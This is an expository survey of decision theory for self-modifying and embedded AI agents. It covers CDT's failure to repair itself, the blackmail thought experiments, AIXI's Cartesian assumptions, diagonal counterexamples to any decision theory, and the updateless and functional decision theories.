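The buyer in the two-stage Adversarial Offer pays $0.20 on Monday to stop himself from choosing a box on Tuesday. A computer program that can edit its own code could instead change on Monday how it will choose on Tuesday. Soares and Fallenstein consider whether this ability makes CDT's faults harmless, since designers could start with CDT if the program would then notice and repair the faults itself. They conclude that the program would repair only some of the faults.

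### The copy timeline

Their example adds a timetable to the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The last two rows assume the agent didn't rewrite itself at time 1.

| Time | What happens | What CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent can rewrite its code | Commit to cooperating |
| 2 | Someone copies the agent | |
| 3 | The agent and its copy can each rewrite their own code | Change nothing |
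| 4 | The two play the prisoner's dilemma | Defect |

At time 1 there is only one program, so whatever it writes into its code will end up in both players. If it keeps following CDT, both will defect and it will get 1, but if it commits to cooperating, both will cooperate and it will get 2. It can't do better by making only the copy cooperate, because the two will be identical. The commitment causes the better result, so CDT recommends that the agent stop using CDT.

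Suppose the agent misses that chance and considers the same change at time 3. The copy is now a separate program, so changing the agent's code no longer affects the copy's. Committing to cooperate is therefore worth one point less than changing nothing, just as cooperating is worth one point less than defecting in the original dilemma. CDT now recommends against the change it recommended earlier. The copy reasons in the same way, so both defect and get 1 point each.

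The agent wants the same things at both times, but it could causally affect the copy's behaviour at time 1 and no longer can at time 3. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. Under CDT, this target changes over time even though the preferences stay the same. An agent at time 1 can foresee the change, and CDT recommends preventing it.

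### The successor to CDT

If the agent could adopt any procedure at all, CDT would recommend one with a fixed standard for choosing. From then on, the agent would do whatever would have been best according to the causal relations at the moment of the change. Arbital's *Son of CDT* is named after this successor procedure.

Suppose an agent rewrites itself at noon and will later face two Newcomb problems. One predictor examined its code at 9 a.m., and the other will examine it at 3 p.m. Both are right 99% of the time. Committing to take one box from the afternoon predictor will cause that predictor to expect one-boxing, so it is worth $990,000, compared with $11,000 for committing to take both. The morning predictor has already made its forecast, so committing to take both of its boxes is worth $1,000 more than committing to take one, as in the standard problem. At noon, CDT therefore recommends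 code that takes one box from the afternoon predictor and two from the morning one, even though the morning predictor probably foresaw this and left its box empty.

Rewriting its decision procedure sooner would let the agent influence more predictors' forecasts, but never all of them. Meacham describes a predictor in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) who makes the forecast before the agent is born. Even a causalist who can bind herself irrevocably to any plan will take both boxes and get $1,000, because she could never have influenced the forecast.

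This is why self-improvement doesn't lead from CDT to a generally good procedure. The agent judges each proposed change by its current procedure, so it sees no benefit in a change that would help only with predictions already made. Once it has adopted the successor, it has no reason to change again, because it still judges everything from the standpoint of the moment it switched. The agent does settle on a procedure, but which one depends on when it switched. Two identical programs that first got the chance to rewrite themselves a week apart would end up with different weaknesses.

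Being able to rewrite itself doesn't give an agent a reason to do so. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that designers could build an agent that can change itself in any way but never does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) uses a similar model and assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility don't depend on whether it has modified itself. That assumption fails when a predictor reads the agent's code and sets the payoffs based on it.

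### Counterfactual Blackmail and Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit the gap. In Counterfactual Blackmail, an AI agent has grown rich on the stock market, and an honest researcher obtains its source code and can use it to predict the agent perfectly. The researcher has also written a virus that will crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only when confident that the agent will pay.

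Once the virus is released, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so CDT recommends paying. The researcher can work this out from the code, and so releases the virus. An agent that would refuse never receives the demand and loses nothing.

CDT can deal with this if the agent acts early enough. If the agent commits to refusing before the researcher obtains its code, the researcher will see that the program refuses and so won't release the virus. CDT recommends this commitment because it saves $100 million.

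In Retro Blackmail, the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides about the virus. The researcher instead uses the agent's *original* source code to predict whether it will. The agent would do best if it had started out as a program that commits to refusing blackmail when it gets the chance, because the researcher would foresee the refusal and leave the agent alone.

But nothing the agent does now can change its original code or what the researcher infers from it. CDT therefore holds the prediction fixed, which gives these losses:

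| | Researcher predicted refusal (no virus) | Researcher predicted payment (virus released) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent commits to refusing | $0 | $150 million |
| Agent leaves its code alone | $0 | $100 million |

Leaving the code alone is never worse than rewriting it, and it is $50 million better if the virus comes. CDT therefore recommends leaving it alone. The researcher foresees this, so the agent ends up paying. An earlier rewrite wouldn't help, because the researcher would still consult the original code.

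The agent might even pay to avoid the improvement. If q is its credence that the researcher predicted payment, it expects the commitment to cost q × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein point out that q could consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph. The agent would then pay $49 million to stop somebody from installing the commitment. After also paying the blackmailer $100 million, it would have lost $149 million over a threat that an agent willing to commit would never have received.

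This case adds little to Newcomb's problem as an argument about which acts are rational. A causalist can say that the virus was coming anyway and that the commitment would only have cost the agent another $50 million. The case is more damaging to the hope that a machine will repair its own decision procedure, because the agent understands the situation completely and could make the repair, but still declines.

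### Does the blackmailer need the source code?

Soares and Fallenstein answer the concern that perfect prediction from stolen code is far-fetched by arguing that partial prediction is enough. Their example is an AI system whose programmers know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. The programmers also have the original code, so they don't need to steal it.

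The argument from the blackmail cases holds even with less accurate predictions. Suppose that the researcher predicts any agent's choice correctly with probability x, and releases the virus whenever the prediction is that the agent will pay. An agent that would pay loses $100x million on average, and one that would refuse loses $150(1 − x) million. It is therefore better to be an agent that refuses whenever x is above 0.6, but CDT gives the same advice for every x because the table above does not depend on x. The researcher could also use records of the agent's behaviour instead of its code, as long as the agent can no longer influence them. The original code alone may be a poor guide to a system that has since learned a great deal, so Retro Blackmail is less plausible against such a system unless the blackmailer also knows what it has learned.

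Access to code is a more realistic assumption when the agents are programs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) studies programs that can read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove, within a fixed limit on the length of the proof, that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots with different limits can cooperate with each other, although they aren't identical. In causal terms, either could gain by defecting, because its output has no effect on the other's. But no program can defect while FairBot cooperates, because FairBot cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent will too.

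A causalist has a better reply if the researcher predicts by running a simulation. As in Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem, the agent may be unable to tell whether it is the simulation. If it is, committing to refuse causes the researcher to hold back the virus, which saves the real agent at least $100 million. If it isn't, committing costs at most $50 million. Under CDT, an agent that cares only about the real agent's money should therefore commit if its credence that it is the simulation is above 1/3. This reply doesn't work against a researcher who analyses the code without running it.

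### Theories that recommend themselves

Philosophers raised the general issue long before anyone applied it to software. In his 1982 article *Causal Decision Theory*, Brian Skyrms observed that choosing a method for a series of decisions is itself a decision, so one can apply a decision theory to it. He called a theory self-recommending for a series if it recommends itself for that series.

Defenders of CDT have accepted that it sometimes fails this test. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, advises committing to one-boxing before the predictor gathers its information, but holds that the evidence favours two-boxing after that. According to *Functional Decision Theory*, Burgess and James Joyce consider this inconsistency over time rational.

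*Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess, 2012) compares the situation to the toxin puzzle, in which somebody will pay you tonight if you sincerely intend to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow. The money doesn't depend on whether you drink it, so you have a reason to form the intention but no reason to carry it out tomorrow.

Meacham makes Skyrms's test more exact. A comprehensive strategy specifies an act for every decision problem an agent could face. A theory is self-recommending, given certain beliefs and desires, if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest. A theory should not have to pass this test in every case, because some agents have good reason to want their later selves to follow a different rule. Examples include someone who expects to forget how a coin landed, someone who expects to start caring only about money, and a drinker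 who knows she will give in to temptation at the bar. Meacham therefore considers only agents who learn from evidence in the standard way, have stable desires, and expect to follow their theory.

CDT fails even when the agent can rewrite its own decision procedure, and it can fail without a predictor. In a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. Eating the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so CDT recommends taking each one. She ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had followed a rule of stopping after 100 pieces, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed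 in Eden.

Deliberative instability can produce the same kind of failure. In Meacham's version of a case by Reed Richter, the man pursued by Death stands halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each. Jackals will eat him if he is still outside in five hours. As he walks towards either city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so CDT recommends turning back. He wanders for four hours, tired and thirsty, until he has to head for the nearer city to escape the jackals. He would gladly have committed to either city at the start.

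Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame such results on the agent's inability to bind itself, not on the theory. Meacham objects that this amounts to saying the agent would be fine in some other situation. The defense would be good if every theory led agents who can't bind themselves to disaster, but a theory that recommends doing what they would have bound themselves to do avoids the disaster. The defense also doesn't apply to Retro Blackmail, where the agent can bind itself but CDT recommends against doing so.

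### The same problem in evidential decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein briefly say that EDT is unstable for similar reasons, but EDT handles both of their main examples against CDT well. It recommends cooperating with the copy at every stage. In Retro Blackmail, an agent that hasn't yet seen the virus treats its commitment to refuse as evidence that the researcher predicted refusal, so EDT recommends committing.

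EDT runs into trouble when the agent observes something. In Evidential Blackmail, EDT recommends paying once the message has arrived. But agents that refuse lose $99.6 million less on average, so before any message arrives, a follower of EDT would pay up to that much to become an agent that refuses. EDT's advice changes in the same way when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. *Functional Decision Theory* adds that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the million is there.

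So CDT's successor mishandles predictions made before the change, while EDT's successor mishandles what the agent had already observed by then. Meacham illustrates the second limit with an agent that has known what the boxes contain since its very first beliefs. Even if this agent can bind itself, EDT never recommends committing to one-boxing, because one-boxing would never have been good news. Meacham doesn't count this against EDT, since such an agent never expects one-boxers to end up richer. That defense isn't available to a causalist facing a prediction made before her birth, because she expects throughout her life that one-boxers will do better and still takes both boxes.

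### Must a theory of rational choice recommend itself?

Many philosophers would say that none of this shows CDT to be false. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls it standard lore that you are sometimes better off being irrational. Suppose you can escape ruin by making a one-time payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, because you can no longer avoid the demand, even if people who wouldn't pay are less likely to receive it. Which kind of agent an engineer should build is a separate question. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, adds that someone who bound himself to one-boxing in advance makes no decision when the boxes arrive. He carries out a plan like an automaton, so his behaviour doesn't show that one-boxing is a rational decision.

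*Functional Decision Theory* replies that if committing to an act is rational, then so is predictably acting as though one had committed, but this assumes what Burgess denies. Pettigrew (2023) gives a more direct argument in *On choosing how to choose*. If a theory is right about which options are permissible, and it implies that using the theory is impermissible, then it is irrational to use a theory that always gives the right answer. Pettigrew finds this absurd.

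Pettigrew's results concern problems in which the agent's choice has no bearing on the state of the world, but they still matter to two ways of defending CDT against the Frustrater and the Adversarial Offer. One uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion, and the other judges each option by the least favourable of several probability distributions. Pettigrew shows that both rules can fail to recommend themselves.

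The argument is weaker when there are predictors. In Pettigrew's set-up, a theory affects the agent's fortunes only through the options it selects, whereas a predictor can reward or punish an agent for the theory itself, or for what it would do in some other situation. If somebody pays people to have false beliefs about arithmetic, it may be rational to acquire those beliefs, but the payment doesn't make them true.

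In Schwarz's example, Newcomb's Revenge, the agent again chooses between an opaque box and both boxes, but the opaque box contains the million only if the predictor found that the agent would take *both* boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes here. If they do, and the predictor makes no mistakes, people who would one-box in the original problem get $1,000 and people who would two-box get $1,001,000. An agent that faces each problem once earns a total of $1,001,000 if it is a one-boxer and $1,002,000 if it is a two-boxer. Which disposition is better therefore depends on how common each kind of predictor is, and Schwarz sees no reason to think that one is more far-fetched than the other.

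A theory can pass the test if it takes such frequencies into account. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, using its initial beliefs, never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that the agent's payoff depends only on how it behaves across all situations, not on how it reaches its decisions. Newcomb's Revenge satisfies this condition, since its predictor responds to behaviour in another problem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport don't find the theorem very satisfying, because an agent that makes a single choice covering every situation has no later decisions to trust or distrust.

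Separating rational acts from useful dispositions protects CDT as a theory of rational acts, but an engineer still can't let a machine that follows CDT choose its own disposition. Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT but cares about others. Suppose each player in the copy game values the other's payoff as much as its own, and let p be the agent's credence that the copy will cooperate. Then cooperating is worth 4p + 3 × (1 − p) = p + 3 and defecting is worth 3p + 2 × (1 − p) = p + 2, so CDT recommends cooperating. Pride can also protect against blackmail, if the agent would give up more than $50 million to thwart the blackmailer. Such an agent still takes both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks that problem practically never comes up. The engineer has to put these traits into the original code, because a selfish agent that follows CDT won't acquire them after someone has copied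 it, for the same reason that it refuses to commit to cooperating at time 3.

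## Why does unlimited computing power not reveal the best choice?

An engineer who has to get the original code right needs a standard for a good decision. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) look for a procedure that would supply one. It would take a description of an environment, an agent inside that environment, and a set of preferences, and return the best act available to the agent. Nobody would need to be able to run it, because it is meant to define what practical programs should approximate.

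In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player that searches the tree of all possible games. No computer can finish that search, but the description defines what a best move is.

Some decisions are hard only because they need more computing power than any machine has. Suppose somebody offers $1 for correctly saying whether a given program will ever stop running. Everyone agrees on what counts as the right answer, although Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can find it in every case. People disagree about which choice is best in Newcomb's problem, even though the arithmetic takes only a minute.

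### Trying every act

The obvious procedure has three steps:

1. List the acts available to the agent.
2. For each act, work out how much utility to expect if the agent performed it.
3. Return the act with the highest figure.

In chess, the rules supply both the legal moves and the position that follows each one. Elsewhere, somebody has to supply them.

Even listing the possible acts can be hard. Soares and Fallenstein mention a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by mutation and selection, to produce an oscillating circuit. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Anyone who had listed the possible designs from a diagram of the intended circuit would have missed this design.

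Soares and Fallenstein set that difficulty aside and focus on step 2. Suppose the agent is a deterministic program in a deterministic world, and an unlimited computer simulates that world exactly. The simulation contains only the act the program performs, and rerunning it gives the same result. To find out what would have happened under a different act, someone has to change the simulation, and the answer depends on what they change.

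A computer with unlimited computing power can simulate a program that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, against an infallible predictor that has read its code. The program gets $1,000. One way to make it take only one box is to overwrite its output at the moment of choice. The opaque box is already empty by then, so the program gets nothing. Another way is to replace its code before the predictor reads it, and then the program gets $1,000,000. The computer can run both simulations perfectly, but that doesn't settle which one shows what would happen if the program took one box.

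### Acts that have probability zero

EDT has a similar difficulty, even though it uses conditional probabilities and doesn't require anyone to alter the world. An accurate description of a deterministic world gives probability 1 to the act the agent will perform and 0 to every other act, so the ratio that defines P(s | a) is 0/0 for each alternative. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, concludes that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own decision can't use conditional probabilities to compare it with alternatives.

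Schwarz disagrees, and points out that many people, from Kolmogorov to Hájek, have argued that a conditional probability can be defined even when its condition has probability zero. One way is to treat P(s | a) as basic instead of calculating it from other probabilities. This keeps EDT's formula defined, but somebody now has to supply the value of P(s | a) for acts that will never happen. The agent's other beliefs no longer determine that value, so more calculation can't find it.

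CDT's formula doesn't divide by the probability of the act, but its causal graph may leave out something important. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that might overheat, where some acts take more computation than others. A graph that leaves out the agent's transistors may also leave out the effect of an act on overheating. They think a better graph could probably include this effect, but it isn't obvious how.

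Another remedy for EDT is to add some randomness, so that every act has a positive probability. Soares and Fallenstein show how this can mislead an agent. Suppose an agent can take route A, which is worth 10, or route B, which is worth 8. It is almost certain to take B, and will take A only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. If it learned that it was taking A, it would conclude that it was damaged and have itself reset, losing, say, 5. Conditional on taking A, it therefore expects 10 − 5 = 5, so EDT recommends B. Making cosmic rays rarer doesn't help, because the agent evaluates A on the assumption that one has already struck.

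A die would be a safer source of randomness. If the agent occasionally picks its route by rolling a die, taking A needn't be a sign of damage. But the source of randomness can also determine whether EDT recommends one box or two in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor knows which choice the agent makes without the die, but can't foresee when the die will override that choice. If the agent usually takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty even when the die makes it take one. If it usually takes one box, the opaque box contains the million even when the die makes it take both. Taking both is worth $1,000 more in either case, so EDT recommends it. If the predictor can foresee the die, EDT recommends one box.

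### AIXI stands outside its environment

The best-known ideal agent with unlimited computation is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It deals with its environment in turns, sending an act and receiving an observation and a reward. AIXI considers a vast class of possible environments, gives more weight to simpler ones, and updates those weights as it learns. It then plans for the highest expected total reward. Its prediction is a weighted average:

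ξ(e ‖ a) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e ‖ a), summing over the environments ν

Here w(ν) is the initial weight of environment ν, and ν(e ‖ a) is the probability that ν produces the observations and rewards e when it receives the acts a. The double bar means that the acts are treated as inputs, not as evidence. Each environment specifies what would follow any act, so AIXI never needs the probability of its own act.

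Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. Hoang points out that under this arrangement, the reward for an act can't depend on how likely the agent was to choose it. The environment can respond to AIXI's past acts, but not to its code.

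AIXI's computing power also creates a problem. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an environment that contains a second AIXI is too hard to compute to be among those AIXI considers, so AIXI gives no weight to the true description of that environment. Wyeth and Hutter favour a variant with a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that lets the agent consider environments as hard to compute as itself. This variant addresses what the agent can believe, but leaves open whether it should treat its own acts as evidence.

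### Putting the agent back into the world

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study that question for an agent that acts repeatedly. In their model, a hidden state of the world can influence both what the agent does and what it observes. The agent's acts are then evidence about the hidden state, and its beliefs no longer determine a single way to evaluate an act. Everitt and colleagues define three, which differ in how the agent estimates the hidden state s:

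- The causal version uses P(s | history), so the act under consideration has no bearing on s.
- The action-evidential version uses P(s | history and next act).
- The policy-evidential version uses P(s | history and whole plan), where the plan covers everything the agent would do later.

They prove that a fourth version, in which the agent intervenes on its whole plan, would give the same predictions as the causal version, because an intervention provides no evidence.

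In one example, a parasite makes people fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. The agent may meet a kitten, which it would enjoy petting. Before that, it can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't yet count its later restraint as evidence, so it sees the doctor.

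In another example, the agent can pay $300,000, before Newcomb's predictor makes its forecast, for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The fine makes two-boxing $1,000 worse than one-boxing, so a causal agent that signs will take one box. If the predictor is right, this agent ends up with $700,000, while evidential agents take one box without a contract and end up with $1,000,000.

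| Problem | Causal | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Newcomb with a contract | Sign, one box | Don't sign, one box | Don't sign, one box |
| Kitten | Pet it | Don't pet it | Don't pet it |
| Kitten, with a doctor available | See the doctor, pet it | See the doctor, don't pet it | Skip the doctor, don't pet it |

Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its followers get. By that test, the causal agent does badly in Newcomb's problem and the evidential agents do badly in the kitten problem, so they conclude that neither approach is the final answer. A committed two-boxer would reject the verdict on the causal agent, and a defender of the tickle defence would question the verdict on the evidential agents.

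The causal version has a further difficulty that doesn't depend on anyone's view of Newcomb's problem. A modeller can describe the same uncertainty either as part of the hidden state or as chance in how the environment responds. Treating all of it as chance doesn't change the probability of any sequence of acts and observations. Both evidential agents behave as before, but the causal agent now behaves exactly like the action-evidential one. Everitt and colleagues say that how to decide in general where to put the uncertainty is still an open question.

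Wyeth and Hutter examine a more direct way to put AIXI inside its world, by having it predict its acts and observations together. Hypotheses that predicted its past acts then gain weight as explanations of its environment, so it reasons much like the action-evidential agent. They prove that, for some sequences of acts, this agent never becomes reliably confident about an environment that just repeats each act back as a reward. A standard correction to its probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever acts the agent takes. They don't know whether the uncorrected agent would ever choose one of the problematic sequences.

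### A problem built against any procedure

Even a complete definition of the best choice wouldn't produce a procedure that always does at least as well as its rivals. For any fixed procedure, somebody can build an environment that rewards the act the procedure doesn't choose. Skalse's *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) gives a careful version of this diagonal argument.

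Let X be any decision theory. An agent may take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it, and otherwise contains $2,000. The agent knows this.

| What X permits in this problem | Opaque box holds | A follower of X gets | A rival could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
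| Either box | $0 | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 |

Extra computing power doesn't help X, because the contents of the box depend on X's answer. Whoever fills the boxes only has to work out what X permits, not predict the person choosing. Everyone who faces this problem finds the same boxes, so X's followers can't use the two-boxer's excuse that other people had better options.

Hoang proves a related result in which an agent fails by its own standards. There are n boxes, and the agent is sure that a predictor knows all its data and its initial beliefs. The predictor puts a prize in the first box that the agent has at most a 1/n probability of choosing. There must be such a box, because the probabilities add up to 1. With ten boxes, the agent is at least 90% confident that it will choose an empty one. Becoming more than 10% confident of choosing the winning box doesn't help, because the prize would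 then be in a different box.

### Which problems are fair?

*Functional Decision Theory* accepts that no theory can outperform all others in every setting, because a mind reader could pay people for following EDT. But the paper claims that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem counts as fair because the predictor responds only to which boxes people take, not to why they take them.

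It isn't clear that this definition excludes the diagonal argument. Skalse observes that the payoff in the two-box problem depends only on which box the agent takes, and that someone could set up the boxes without knowing which theory the agent follows. *Functional Decision Theory* discusses a similar game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. It calls the game intuitively unfair to FDT, and suggests comparing FDT's result with a CDT agent's result when the CDT agent has to act differently from a copy of itself. But the paper has no general, principled way to translate a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another.

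Skalse considers the reply that followers of different theories don't face the same problem. If they know which theory they follow, they can foresee their own choices, so they have different beliefs even with identical boxes in front of them. In Newcomb's problem, someone who knows he follows EDT can infer that the million is probably there, while someone who knows he follows CDT can infer that it probably isn't. Treating these as different problems would block the diagonal argument, but it would also rule out many comparisons between one-boxers and two-boxers.

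One could also say that X is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But a follower of another theory who takes the $2,000 hardly seems to be making a mistake. Rationality would then depend on which theory a person already follows, and Skalse doesn't see how to make sense of that.

Schwarz objects that the definition of fairness isn't neutral, because "depends on" can mean different things. If it refers to evidence, EDT often does better than FDT. If it refers to what would happen under different choices, a causalist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* likewise accepts the spirit of judging theories by the utility they achieve, but calls the idea "importantly underspecified".

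A strict definition of fairness can also exclude ordinary situations. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a bargaining game in which two players each name a whole number of dollars and each gets that amount if the total is at most $10. According to the post, for any agent there is some problem in which a rival does better. One reply objects that a game against a sophisticated opponent may not be fair, because the opponent might respond to how a player arrived at a demand. But people who bargain care about each other's reasons, so a theory that guarantees good results only in fair problems may guarantee little about bargaining.

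Weak predictors make the boundary even harder to draw. In the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes a "predictor" whose only line of code tells it to defect. A note in the code claims that it defects only because it knows its opponent will. This program defects whatever its opponent does, but a slightly better predictor might respond a little to the opponent's behaviour. Abram Demski, another researcher, agrees that an agent should ignore a sufficiently weak predictor, but neither he nor Kosoy is sure what to require of a good agent.

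### What is impossible, what is disputed and what is unproved

If the two-box problem in the diagonal argument counts as a legitimate test, the argument rules out any procedure that does at least as well as every rival in every problem. This result is weaker than it may sound. Hoang compares his own theorem to the "no free lunch" theorems about learning, which suggest that no single property distinguishes the good learning algorithms, but people still have good reasons to prefer some learning algorithms to others. The diagonal argument also doesn't show that individual problems lack a best choice. In Skalse's example, anyone who knows what X permits can see which box holds more money.

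There is no agreed definition of the best choice, but no theorem shows that agreement is impossible. EDT defines the best choice given a set of conditional probabilities, and CDT defines it given a causal graph. People disagree about which definition to use and where its inputs should come from, and a good enough argument could settle the dispute. Kosoy thinks it is a mistake to seek a definition of this kind, because it assumes that the agent already has a description of its environment. Real agents have to learn one, and Kosoy argues that one can't say what such a description means without saying how an agent would learn it.

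There is also no proof that any proposed procedure does well across a broad class of problems involving predictors. AIXI is optimal on average over its class of environments, but none of them has access to its internal workings. The case for FDT rests on examples and on its proponents' report that they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which it loses to a rival. Agents that evaluate their acts by searching for proofs can reach the wrong answer even with unlimited time, and the known guarantees for learning agents apply only under restrictive conditions. Hoang suggests the more modest aim of finding a desirable property and proving that only a certain family of decision procedures has it.

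## Does it help to choose policies or program outputs instead of acts?

Most of the theories discussed so far evaluate an act when the agent has to perform it, using everything the agent has observed by then. Two proposals change what the agent evaluates. In the first, the agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to each observation it might make, and judges policies by the beliefs it had before it observed anything. In the second, the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor. Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) combine these ideas, but the ideas are separate, and each solves problems that the other doesn't.

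### Choosing before observing

*Functional Decision Theory* discusses a version of Newcomb's problem, due to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. One holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing the million. The predictor is right 99% of the time.

Once the agent sees the million, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000, so CDT and EDT both recommend taking both. The predictor can foresee this, so followers of either theory usually find the second box empty. The four possible policies have these average results:

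| If the million is there | If it isn't | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

An agent that chooses the best policy in advance and keeps to it will usually see the million, and will then leave $1,000 behind.

In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor has to predict how the agent would respond to seeing a full box. If it only predicted whether the agent would take one box or two, an agent could make every prediction wrong by taking both boxes when it saw the million and one when it didn't. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) avoids this contradiction by making predictions depend on the agent's policy instead of its act.

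The agent in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem is in a similar position. It is dying in the desert, and a driver offers it a lift to the city if it will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine there. She can't enforce the payment, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent reaches the city, it gains nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. An agent that knows this about itself can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it behind.

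Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. *Functional Decision Theory* argues that the two problems are equivalent and that people react differently because of the framing. One difference it mentions is that a hitchhiker who doesn't pay betrays someone who saved their life. That could also be a good reason to pay, though the stated payoffs leave it out.

In a case called counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this and learns that the coin landed heads, so it knows it will get nothing in return if it pays.

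Suppose the agent starts with $100 and the predictor is perfect. An agent that would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that would refuse ends up with $100 either way. Paying is the better policy whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.5%. But after the coin has landed heads, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing.

### Updateless decision theory

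Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, uses counterfactual mugging to illustrate the proposal that came to be called UDT. The agent is an algorithm S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The world is also a program, or one of several programs the agent thinks it might be. The agent looks for every place where these programs run S on X, or run something logically equivalent, and works out what would happen for each possible output. It then returns the output with the highest value of:

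EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(E) × U(E), summing over the possible histories E

Here a history E describes how all the programs run, P_Y(E) is the agent's credence in that history supposing that S returns Y when given X, and U(E) is the history's utility. The agent includes histories that conflict with what it has observed. In counterfactual mugging, it still counts the $10,000 it would have received on tails, even after seeing heads.

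The agent still takes evidence into account. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls without replacement from an urn that holds five red and five white, and the agent earns points for forecasting the colors accurately. If the first ball is red, the agent's best forecast for the second is a 4/9 chance of red, as in ordinary updating, because its forecast after a red ball matters only in histories where a red ball came first. UDT and ordinary updating recommend different choices when what the agent would do after one observation affects what happens in histories where it observes something else.

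Dai left two large problems open: how to build what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which the agent needs to estimate the logical consequences of its output, and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

### The rule of functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed a closely related theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. Its rule is:

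FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what it has observed, and G is a graph of how the variables in its model depend on one another. V is the utility of the outcome, E is expected value, and "argmax over a" picks the act a with the highest expected utility. On the right-hand side, FDT(P, G, x) is a node in the agent's model that represents the result of this same calculation. The "do" is Pearl's intervention, which here sets that node to a instead of setting the node for the act. The agent can have a node for the result without knowing the result in advance, and a standard theorem about computable functions shows how a program can refer to itself in this way.

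The corresponding rule for CDT maximizes E(V | do(act = a), x). It sets the node for the physical act and uses the observation x to update the agent's beliefs. FDT instead uses x to select which node to set. If an FDT agent had observed something else, it would have set the node for its output given that observation.

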